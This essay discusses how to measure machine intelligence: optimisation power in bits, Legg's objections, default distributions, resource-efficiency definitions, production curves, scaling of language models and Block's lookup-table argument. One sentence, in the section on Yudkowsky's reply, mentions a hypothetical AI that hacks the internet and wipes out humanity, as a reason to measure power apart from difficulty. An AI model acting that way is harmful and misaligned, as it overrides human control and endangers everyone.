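Scoring an agent by universal intelligence requires a weighted list of every computable environment. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure called optimisation power, which requires only one outcome and a ranking of the alternatives. It expresses how unlikely an outcome drawn at random from all the possibilities would be to rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. Like universal intelligence, it measures results and ignores how the agent got them.

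### How to count the bits

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost any other arrangement of them would be useless as a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do drive would still suit the owner less well. For instance, putting the air conditioner's parts back together at random would nearly always leave it broken. Better cars are possible, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements are as good as the Corolla.

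To measure the target, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Count those at least as good as the outcome it achieved, including that outcome itself. Then divide by the number of all possible outcomes, which gives the chance that a random draw would do as well. Finally, take the logarithm to base 2 and change the sign, so that a smaller target gives a larger number:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

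Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and an agent gets the second best. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome would have taken 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst none. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Bits from independent tasks add up. If a quarter of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the agent's result in one task, and an eighth are in another, then 1/32 of the combinations are at least as good in both, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

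The ranking can't be chosen after seeing the outcome, because any outcome could then get the highest score. If a coin lands in some jumbled sequence over 30 tosses, one could say that it preferred exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore attributes preferences to a system only where this helps to predict what happens. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves, so it is useful to treat winning as its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a separate measure of how far one can see a system as optimising a goal.

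### Tiny targets that are easy to hit

Legg objected in the comments that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. If every step uphill leads towards the best point, a simple program will find it however large the space. But even a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the ranking has no pattern, or if steps uphill lead away from the best points.

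Suppose a program has to print a whole number, where smaller numbers are better, and it always prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the program has hit the best of 10¹⁰ possible outcomes and exerted 33 bits of optimisation power. If the printer has room for twenty digits, the same program with the same output has exerted 66 bits.

A commenter called Toby gave a sharper contrast that October, under Yudkowsky's follow-up post. One task is to output ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two of the 2 to the power of ten million possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success requires 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, even though a few lines of code can do it. The other is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. This task is much harder, but it requires fewer bits of optimisation power because far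 more strings qualify.

An easy problem and a hard one can also have the same score. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, compares subtraction with a famous problem in logic. In the subtraction, the solver knows x and z and must find the y that makes x + y = z. In the logic problem, the solver must find the true-or-false settings that make a long expression true, and no known method does this quickly in every case. One can choose the numbers and the expression so that a random guess has the same chance of being right in both, say one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each solution then scores 1,000 bits, although a schoolchild with enough paper could do the subtraction.

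### Yudkowsky's reply and Legg's answer

Yudkowsky replied that people should not confuse the power exerted in solving a problem with how difficult it feels, or with the intelligence used. Difficulty depends on the solver. A programmer far better than any human might find writing Deep Blue as easy as listing the Fibonacci numbers, but the program would play chess just as well. People keep their hearts beating without feeling any effort, though part of the brain constantly works on it.

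He also thought critics were comparing the wrong things. Deep Blue's programmers made one large effort, after which they could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997, had to make an effort in every game. Yudkowsky would compare Kasparov with Deep Blue and leave out the programmers. He gave Toby a similar answer. Anyone who finds the string of identical bits easy has already invented, almost without noticing, the short program that prints it. Someone who could only submit whole strings to a tester, with no clue to the rule, would find that string harder to hit than a song.

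Legg answered that he knew all this from his own work on defining machine intelligence, and that the objection still stood. Yudkowsky had offered the measure in bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, but a very simple program on modest hardware, which clearly isn't a powerful mind, can get an enormous score.

Legg thought the only way to deny the point was to believe strongly in the "no free lunch" theorem, from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). If every possible ranking of a million outcomes were equally likely, a solver would need about half a million tries on average to find the best one, whatever order it tried them in. The size of the target would then be a fair measure of difficulty, but in practice it isn't, because real problems have patterns that a solver can use.

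Much of the dispute depends on whether the solver can see the problem or only test guesses. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter assume that the solver can see it. Much as the C-test does, they define a problem's difficulty as the smallest sum of length and logarithm of running time among the programs that solve it. The program must also print a proof that its answer is correct. Otherwise "print 1" would count as a solution to any problem whose answer is 1.

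Alpcan and colleagues give the example of finding where 3x² + x is largest for x between −1 and 1, to a precision of 0.001. An exhaustive search would check about 2,000 points, and the base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is about 11. A few lines of calculus leave only three candidates, −1, −1/6 and 1, and the answer is 1. They prove that the logarithm of the number of points is an upper limit on difficulty, apart from a constant and a term for listing the points, because a program can always check them all. The true difficulty can be far lower. An agent that finds the single best outcome exerts optimisation power equal to that logarithm, so Yudkowsky's measure is roughly an upper limit on difficulty. For the string of identical bits, that limit is ten million, but the difficulty by this definition is only the length of a short program and proof, plus perhaps 25 bits for tens of millions of steps.

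Legg is therefore right about solvers that can see the problem, and Yudkowsky is right about solvers that can only guess and test. Yudkowsky also shows that power is worth defining separately from difficulty. He was concerned with the dangers of AI, and a machine that hacked into the internet and wiped out humanity would be no less dangerous if people thought its program was simple. But this defence gives up the claim that the bits measure a mind. By October he was saying that he did not equate intelligence with raw power in a single domain, and he reserved the word for efficient optimisation across many domains. Covering many domains requires a list of tasks and weights, the same requirement that first caused problems for Legg and Hutter.

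The bits don't measure the quality of an algorithm either. Tim Tyler, another commenter, pointed out that if time isn't counted, the top score usually goes to exhaustive search, which tries everything. Someone replied in the 2012 discussion that the measure already includes time, because it counts only what a system actually achieves. A machine that is still searching when its owners smash it after a year without results has exerted no optimisation power. This reply works if the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, electricity and deadline. The same search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years.

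Even for one system, the total number of bits depends on how often it runs. Deep Blue adds to its total with every game it wins, so a thousand similar wins produce a thousand times as many bits as one, although the program is no better. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, avoids this by measuring optimisation in bits and using "optimisation power" to mean bits per unit of time.

### A password to a fortune

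Suppose the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could. His optimisation power is therefore much greater than Einstein's, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky answered a similar objection about bodies. A commenter remarked that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, a man who lost his limbs would become much less intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that the man would lose power, but said that his intelligence lay in how efficiently he used whatever resources he had left. That is convincing for limbs, which are separate from the thinking. But the password is in the idiot's head and makes him think of an action that would never occur to Einstein, and thinking of the right action is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Dividing by resources doesn't help, since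 logging in takes a few seconds.

Universal intelligence deals with this case better because it tests the agent in other environments. If the password consists of 40 random bits, an environment that accepts only that password normally needs a program about 40 bits longer, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a trillion. The idiot's luck therefore hardly affects his score. Optimisation power, however, depends on what happens in the one world where the account exists. Averaging it over many goals wouldn't remove the problem, because money helps with most of them.

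### What would have happened otherwise

A plain count of outcomes also depends on how one describes them. Suppose a robot tidies a room. If the possible outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy", it has exerted 1 bit of optimisation power. If the outcomes are instead every possible arrangement of the socks and books, nearly all are untidy, and the same robot may have exerted hundreds of bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from 2023, replaces the count with a default distribution. This gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing, or takes some standard action:

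$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

If the room would have stayed untidy with probability 2047/2048 without the robot, the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimisation power, however one lists the arrangements. If somebody was about to tidy the room anyway, the robot has exerted almost none. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's follow-up post of 27 October 2008. As *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* summarises it, a process is more powerful the less likely its goals were to come about without it.

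A suitable default can also remove Legg's counterexamples, but someone has to choose it. If the default is a string of random bits, a program that prints ten million zeros exerts 9,999,999 bits, as before. If the default is a new file that the computer has already filled with zeros, the program exerts none. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first button takes vastly more optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press. If the default is to press one of the two at random, the difference is only one bit. The same reader thought that finding the right default was "the entire problem", since it requires knowing in advance which things are easy. Yudkowsky had told Legg much the same in 2008, that whoever replaces equal weights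 with better ones is putting their own intelligence into the problem.

The default is thus as much a matter of choice as the reference machine in universal intelligence, though an experiment can sometimes settle it. One can set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in it only once, and record what happens each time. Even then, somebody has to decide whether to compare the robot with an empty room or with a robot that moves at random. Nobody can run such an experiment for the designers of the Corolla.

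### How much better, as well as how rare

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI that is nothing to fear because its solution, though ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, is only slightly better. One reply attributed this to the problem rather than to a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are at least 99 per cent as good as a perfect one, the first bit of optimisation achieves nearly all the possible value, and another hundred bits add almost nothing.

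The omission matters more when an action has uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the bits over its possible outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default, and the agent values them at 0, 3 and 4 (their utilities). An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, while a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst has only 2. Yet the gamble scores higher, averaging 0.79 bits to the safe action's 0.58.

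Utilities are hard to put into the formula because their scale and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The 2023 post tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the expected utility under the default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 4 and 8, the best accounts for 8/12 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome worth minus one million, with no chance of happening, raises the score to 1.58 bits, the same as if one had ignored the utilities and counted outcomes. These figures contradict the post's claim that such an addition can push the score as low as one likes, but an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction.

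The post also reviews John Wentworth's approach, which converts utilities into probabilities so that raising expected utility is equivalent to shortening the description of what happens. This produces bits, but each extra bit is just an extra unit of utility, so multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the differences in power by ten.

There is a general reason for these failures. Ideally, a measure would change continuously, ignore the scale and zero point of the utilities, and treat a gamble as the average of its parts. It would also be zero when expected utility is the same as under the default, and rise whenever expected utility rises. Any measure that meets all these conditions is just expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition on gambles. He defines the amount of optimisation as the smallest change to the default probabilities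 that would have given an equally good expected result, so an agent gets no credit for unnecessary changes. This takes account of utilities without depending on their scale, but it does not answer Legg's objection, because a trivial program can change the probabilities as much as an ingenious one.

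## Two agents with the same results and different costs

Suppose two agents do equally well across the same wide range of tasks, but one uses far more computation than the other. Luke Muehlhauser and his co-authors described this case in 2012, and the agent using less computation seemed more intelligent to them. Both agents would score the same on universal intelligence and optimisation power, because neither measure counts computation. Some researchers have therefore added resources to the definition of intelligence. The simplest way is to divide results by the resources used, but this fails badly when the results differ. Comparing agents at each level of resources works better, although it often gives no overall winner.

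### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

In October 2008 Yudkowsky suggested measuring a system's optimisation power and dividing it by the resources used. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue was also a specialist. It examined hundreds of millions of chess moves per second, but it had no model of anything beyond the board, so it couldn't have stopped Kasparov from knocking the computer off the table.

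The definition includes the word "efficient" largely because of evolution. Natural selection produced the bee, the beaver and the human brain, so it optimises across many domains, and it would outrank any engineer if judged by results alone. But it works by trying out real organisms, nearly all of which bring no improvement. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky argues that human engineers would produce far better designs than biology has if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He calls evolution the limiting case of a designer with zero intelligence.

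The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted the definition. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes general intelligence as the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimisation.

Kurzweil's definition treats resources differently. Under it, intelligence depends on how close an agent comes to the best possible use of its limited resources. Taken literally, this means a thermostat is perfectly intelligent if nobody could make better use of its few parts.

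Wang treats scarcity as the condition under which intelligence operates, and doesn't divide results by resources used. If a system knows a procedure that solves a problem and has the resources to run it, ordinary computation is enough. Intelligence is needed when the system is finite, must respond in real time and can't restrict which tasks arrive. Wang calls the resources "insufficient" rather than "limited" because a system with limited resources could cope by accepting only easy tasks. He also counts an adjustment as adaptive if it was reasonable given past experience, even if it then fails. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think success at tasks should count slightly more, which would bring the definition closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

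The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed two measures of intelligence in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). "Pragmatic general intelligence" is similar to Legg and Hutter's score, with chosen weights for goals as well as environments. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts that score for the computation used. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* sums up the second idea: an agent that works quickly with few resources is smarter than one that does the same thing slowly with more.

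### A rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter considered several definitions of this kind, including Kurzweil's and Wang's, and rejected the mention of resources as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are fundamental to reality, every agent already works within them, and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful form of computation, and it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent.

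They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They think nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400, so dividing performance by brain mass would make this rat 700 times as intelligent as a person.

The rat and Muehlhauser's frugal agent both match another agent's results with fewer resources, yet most people's intuitions about them probably differ. One explanation is that people infer different things about how the agents think. An agent that needs far more computation is probably trying options that a better thinker would skip, whereas a larger brain is weaker evidence of this. If two agents ran the same program and one used ten times as much electricity because its chip was older, few people would call that agent less intelligent. If so, the intuition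 about the frugal agent is at least partly about how it thinks, and its lower use of resources is only a clue to that.

The claim that a resource clause is superfluous also has a weakness. The agent with the highest universal intelligence is AIXI, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that its ideal policy doesn't account for the agent's own computation. Even an environment with a short description can take enormous computation to predict. If resource limits are fundamental, the best agent by the formula can't exist.

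*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) goes further by rejecting universal intelligence and defining intelligence only for agents with finite memory, finite computing speed and a finite channel to the world. Such an agent can't hold a complete copy of the world, so it has to build a simpler model that keeps what matters for its actions. This is a good reason to include limits in a theory of how intelligence works, but a weaker reason to include them in a score, since an agent with a poor model will usually get poor results anyway.

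Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. But a test with a time limit gives everyone the same resources and compares their results, so someone who finishes a one-hour exam in 40 minutes normally gets no extra marks.

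Legg and Hutter's score does reward one kind of efficiency, learning from less data. In a game where the reward for pressing the right button halves every round, an agent that presses it from the second round onwards gets half of the total, while one that starts in the eleventh round gets about a thousandth. The score also deals with much of the problem of evolution, because evolution's failed trials take place in the environment and lose reward. But an agent that thinks for a million years before each move loses nothing, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts.

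Legg and Hutter describe a key goal of AI as finding the algorithms that give the most intelligence per unit of computation. This goal makes sense only if intelligence doesn't already account for computation, because otherwise dividing by computation would count it twice.

### A phone, a supercomputer and a ratio

Critics object that definitions which include costs reduce intelligence to efficiency. They may mean that a weak system with low costs counts as more intelligent than a strong one with high costs. They may mean that the word "efficient" is redundant, because an agent's goals can already cover costs. Or they may mean that "more intelligent" now means only "has lower costs" and leaves out how the agent does the task.

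A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal compared a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grade pupil with a phone that thinks at the level of a second-grade pupil using a thousandth of the resources. The phone would count as more intelligent under the proposal, but the reader expected people to call the supercomputer more intelligent, because in ordinary English the word refers to power.

Suppose a strong agent exerts 20 bits of optimisation power using 1,000 units of computation, and a weak agent exerts 10 bits using 1 unit. Dividing optimisation power by computation gives 20/1,000 = 0.02 for the strong agent and 10/1 = 10 for the weak one, so the weak agent is 500 times as intelligent by this definition.

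This happens because small targets take disproportionately many tries to hit. An agent that guesses at random needs 2ᵏ tries on average to hit a k-bit target, so it achieves k/2ᵏ bits per try.

| Size of target | Average number of random tries | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.16 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.0098 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.000019 |

The guesser is the same in every row, but its efficiency is 512 times lower for a 20-bit target than for a 10-bit one. An agent can therefore improve its efficiency just by choosing easier targets.

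The two agents in the example are about equally good by the standard of random search. Suppose the weak agent runs 1,000 times, and each run gives a random outcome from the best thousandth, a target of about 10 bits. The best of these outcomes will be about one in a million, or 20 bits, for a total of 1,000 units. The strong agent used the same number of units to get the same result. One could build this comparison into the score by subtracting the logarithm of the resources used. The strong agent would then score 20 − log₂ 1,000, or about 10, and the weak agent would score 10 − log₂ 1 = 10.

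Subtraction is fair only when agents have to guess blindly. Suppose an agent must set a row of 20 switches correctly, and a display shows how many are right. It can test the switches one at a time and keep each change that helps, so it needs at most 20 tests. A row of 40 switches needs at most 40. The agent gets at least one bit per test however small the target is, so dividing by the number of tests works well here. The right adjustment therefore depends on the problem.

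Muehlhauser's example doesn't require a ratio, because the two agents have equal results. A rule that compared resource use only to break ties would also favour the agent that used fewer resources, and it would still place the supercomputer above the phone. But under that rule, the smallest improvement in results would outweigh any increase in resource use. Anyone who wants a rule between the tie-break and the ratio has to decide how many extra resources a better result is worth.

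Ratios are still useful for narrower purposes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measures in bits per joule, but presents them as a way to report efficiency, not as a universal intelligence score. Engineers can use such ratios to compare designs on the same benchmark if they agree on where the system ends and which costs to include. For example, the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but comparing it with an AI system requires deciding whether to count the cooling equipment.

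### Costs written into the goals

Tim Tyler argued that Yudkowsky didn't need the word "efficient". If people care about the resources an agent uses, they can include them in whatever the agent is trying to optimise. An agent that faces a wide range of problems will then score lower for waste wherever waste matters. The London taxi driver is already judged on time, because a driver who spends ten minutes at the kerb planning the route will arrive late.

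Another reader reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of "resource". Something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another, so saving it matters because of the other goals it could serve. Once the score covers everything an agent wants, there are no other goals to save resources for, and dividing the score by the resources used makes no sense.

Tyler's proposal is easy to apply to costs that arise within the task, such as fuel, failed attempts or minutes on the road. Computation is harder, because rewards in Legg and Hutter's framework can't depend on how long an agent thinks. One could add a clock to the environment, or deduct points for processor time, but someone would have to choose the rate. Suppose one program earns 60 points after running for 1 second, and another earns 80 after 100 seconds. If each second deducts 1 point, the quick program wins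 by 59 to −20, but if each second deducts a hundredth of a point, the slow one wins by 79 to 59.99.

The word "efficient" is therefore redundant if the task distribution already includes suitably weighted costs. This treats cost as one of the results, as the performance view does, rather than equating intelligence with efficiency.

Tyler's approach also separates two reasons for preferring the frugal agent, its lower waste and its method. If electricity is free and nobody is waiting for an answer, Muehlhauser's two agents get the same score. Someone who still thinks the frugal agent is more intelligent can't be objecting to the waste and is probably thinking about method.

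### Cheaper without thinking differently

A definition that divides results by resource use can separate two agents with equal results only by how much they use. How much this reveals about their methods depends on which resource is measured. Moving a program to a chip that uses half the electricity doubles its results per joule, although the program takes the same steps as before. Counting steps avoids this problem, because two programs that get the same results in different numbers of steps must be following different procedures. But the count doesn't show how the procedures differ. One program may use a pattern that the other doesn't, or its programmer may only have removed a redundant loop.

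The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, acknowledges that his use of "intelligence" leaves out method. He thinks the word has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term, but he keeps "intelligence" and uses it as a synonym for efficiency. He is concerned with whether an agent can achieve its goals in varied situations, whatever its inner process. This suits his argument that a highly capable agent could have almost any final goal.

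However, Armstrong uses "efficiency" to mean getting results, not using few resources. He calls AIXI the best agent in theory and writes of computable agents that approximate its efficiency, although he knows that AIXI is impossible to build. His wording therefore doesn't support dividing by resources.

Some recent definitions are meant to cover both an agent's costs and what happens inside it. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) measures capability and efficiency separately. Capability is an agent's average success over a chosen range of environments. Efficiency is the useful information the agent gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful if it concerns the parts of the environment that matter for the agent's goal.

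Djordjevic illustrates this with a task in which an agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. Three agents train on eight examples each. One learns the rule, one memorises the right action for all four combinations of bits, and one remembers only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic measures energy in multiples of the smallest amount that erasing one bit can dissipate, and estimates capability over 1,000 environments with up to four irrelevant bits.

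| Agent | Accuracy in training | Useful information | Energy dissipated | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 100% | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every combination | 100% | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Remembers the irrelevant bit | 50% | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents have the same results in training, but the one that learned the rule does much better outside training. The difference in energy is less informative, because Djordjevic assumes that the larger memory erases three bits per example and the smaller ones two. The agent that learned nothing useful used as little energy as the one that learned the rule, so low energy use alone doesn't indicate intelligence. Djordjevic points out that efficiency in this sense can't be the whole of intelligence, because a trained system that has stopped learning gains no new information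 and so has zero efficiency, even if it is highly capable.

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) keeps the ratio but changes the numerator. It counts the explanatory knowledge that a system creates per unit of time, computation or data, and excludes anything that already followed from what the system knew. A system that only learns to do a familiar task with fewer resources does not score higher on this measure. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills has a similar form. Such definitions don't equate greater intelligence with lower resource use, but they still have the problems of dividing by a resource.

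### Two curves that cross

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and suggested using a production function. In economics, a production function gives the output of a farm or factory for every combination of inputs, such as land, labour and machinery. For an agent, it would give the results on a task for every combination of computation, memory, data and other resources, and would also depend on features of the agent's design.

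Suppose agent A gets 10 bits from 1 unit of computation, and 2 more bits for each tenfold increase in computation. Agent B gets only 4 bits from 1 unit, but gains 5 more for each tenfold increase.

| Computation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 bits | 4 bits |
| 10 units | 12 bits | 9 bits |
| 100 units | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| 1,000 units | 16 bits | 19 bits |
| 10,000 units | 18 bits | 24 bits |

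A does better below 100 units and B does better above, so neither is better overall. A would be better overall than a third agent that got 1 bit less than A at every level.

The crossing also complicates the case of two agents with equal results. To get 10 bits, A needs 1 unit of computation and B needs about 16, so A is the frugal agent. To get 19 bits, B needs 1,000 units and A needs about 32,000, so B is the frugal one. Comparing two agents at one level of results therefore doesn't show which would use less computation at another. A defender of efficiency who calls the frugal agent more intelligent would have to say at which level of results.

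Dividing by resources hides all this, because both agents have their highest ratio of bits to computation at the smallest budget, where A leads by 10 to 4. Chen raises a related objection to defining intelligence as learning efficiency, since the skill gained for a given effort varies greatly along the learning curve. Comparing the agents by their gain from a little more computation favours B instead. At every budget, B gains two and a half times as much as A, even where B is still far behind.

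Several recent papers also describe performance as a curve or frontier. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes plotting what agents achieve against the energy and computation they use. It adds that a good agent often shouldn't use the maximum on every step, but should think harder when it is uncertain and the answer matters. A single total for resources wouldn't show how well an agent allocates them. *From Grind to Grasp* defines, for each limit on work, the shortest extra input that an agent needs to reach a required performance. Raising the limit never makes the necessary input longer, so information and computation can partly replace each other. An agent that uses more computation than another may therefore just have received less extra input.

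Hanson would treat intelligence as one of the agent's features, rather than as its output or its output per unit of cost. Researchers already study how people's output at various tasks changes with IQ while other inputs stay within a normal range. Hanson thought even this was hard, and he didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems and very wide ranges of tasks. Someone would have to decide which features of a system count as its intelligence.

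### How to measure the output

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since it hits a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation. One reader noted that even this comparison is incomplete, because nobody knows what either mind would do with the other's resources.

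Yudkowsky said he really wanted to compare systems by how well they perform with the same resources. He accepted that this might give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked. This position is very close to Hanson's. Yudkowsky's argument that engineers are more intelligent than evolution already made this kind of comparison, since it gave the engineers as many years and experiments as evolution had.

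Yudkowsky was less convinced that production functions would solve the problem, because he didn't see how an economist would measure the output. Economists usually deal with goods that people can count and exchange, but a second copy of a hypothesis or a drug design is worth little to someone who has the first. Market prices would help, but hedge funds and other traders would still need some way to judge value. The prices that people put on human IQ are no guide outside the human range, and Yudkowsky asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund.

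The inputs raise a similar difficulty. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-run mind would divide a resource such as computing power among its tasks so that moving a little from one task to another wouldn't improve the total. Someone who assumed this could infer how much each resource is worth to the mind. But an observer who sees a mind favour processor time over memory can't tell whether memory is less useful or the mind is bad at using it. Creative agents also find ways to skip the intermediate steps that an economist would list as separate tasks, and an AI might even replace money with something else.

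Hanson answered that a production function was still far closer to reality than a single division, and that without market prices it would be even harder to group and measure the inputs. Both points seem right, and the two proposals fit together. Yudkowsky's bits, despite their own problems, measure output without relying on prices, and Hanson's curves show how that output changes with resources. The table of agents A and B combines them. Yudkowsky later gave curves a central place himself, in a paper that *New report* introduces. He asks there how much a mind gains by investing its work in bigger brains, faster brains or better designs, and proposes that people who disagree about this write down their return-on-investment curves.

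### Computation as a source of intelligence

At a conference in 2006, an AI researcher suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing speed, memory and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that an agent is surely less intelligent if it uses more of these to do the same task. He compared the suggestion to a mistake the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had complained about, in which people count lines of code as produced instead of spent.

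Many years later, another reader remarked that the words "the same task" had changed the question. The researcher may have meant that agents with more computation can do more, and experience with language models has largely supported this. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that training computation is a good measure of intelligence for well-trained models of the same general design. He made a rougher comparison with neurons in species closely related to humans.

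The two views are compatible. Agent B does better with ten times the computation because it moves along its curve. If A then matches B's results with less computation, A has the better curve at that point. More computation can therefore make a given design more intelligent, even though needing more than another design for the same results can be a sign of waste.

Scaling also shows why results divided by computation would be a poor measure of intelligence. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models fell by only about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in training computation. Under that measure, nearly every larger model would have been less intelligent than the one before it, although it could do more. Since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation per answer but lets them solve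 much harder problems in mathematics.

But computation alone doesn't explain the results. Barak observes that small models with good fine-tuning, the short phase of training that makes a model useful as an assistant, can compete in people's preferences with models that took about 100 times as much computation to train. He attributes this to usefulness, and thinks nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from the long first phase of training. However, the first phase also varies in quality. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, using about the same total computation. The smaller model did better on most tests. Both were the same general kind of language model, so equal amounts of computation can lead to different results even within one design.

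## A stored table of answers and a calculation that gives the same answers

Two systems can give identical answers even if one works out each answer and the other looks it up in a table. Universal intelligence gives both the same score because it measures only behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a table that could keep up its side of any conversation and argued that it would have no intelligence. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on method. Several replies show only that nobody could build the table, though they also raise the possibility that people dislike its enormous size rather than its method.

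### A machine that looks up every reply

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some AI researchers and philosophers defined intelligence as passing this test. Block first improves their definition by removing the judge, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Block's version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody ever makes. He says "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may choose to act stupid.

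He then describes a machine that fits this definition. People can type only a finite number of possible conversations in an hour. A vast team of programmers lists all those in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

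This machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. His argument has three premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then every machine with this capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up all its replies could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.

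It follows that the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block calls this view psychologism. The second premise is only that the machine is logically possible. Block thinks this is sufficient because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim.

Block's conclusion rules out one method without requiring any particular alternative. He would still call Martians intelligent if they talked and wrote like us but processed information quite differently. He also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not to compare how intelligent people are. Someone could accept his whole argument and still rank thinking systems by their results.

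The third premise is the most open to doubt. Block supports it with a story about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until one learns that his moves only echo someone else's intelligence. But Block adds that a table produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, would be just as unintelligent. He says the table lacks "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that one could disagree with him. The table does process information, though inefficiently, and that, together with its behaviour, might make it somewhat intelligent.

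### Accepting the table or adding a second requirement

Legg and Hutter call the table "worrisome" and acknowledge that it challenges their measure and every other behavioural test. They reply that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, since either way it can solve a huge range of problems. They accept that the table would behave as Block describes, but dispute whether its lack of thought would matter. This is a reasonable answer from people who want powerful machines, but it doesn't show that Block is wrong about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", which is all he claimed to discuss.

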